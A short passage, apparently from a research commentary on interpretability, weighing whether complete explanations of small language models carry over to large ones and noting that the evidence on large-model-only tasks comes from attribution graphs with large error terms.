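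Gao's bet depends on complete explanations of small models being useful for large ones. Tigges and colleagues' results suggest they can be, but only for tasks that small models already do well. A stronger test would be a task that only large models can do, but most of the available evidence on such tasks comes from attribution graphs with large error terms.
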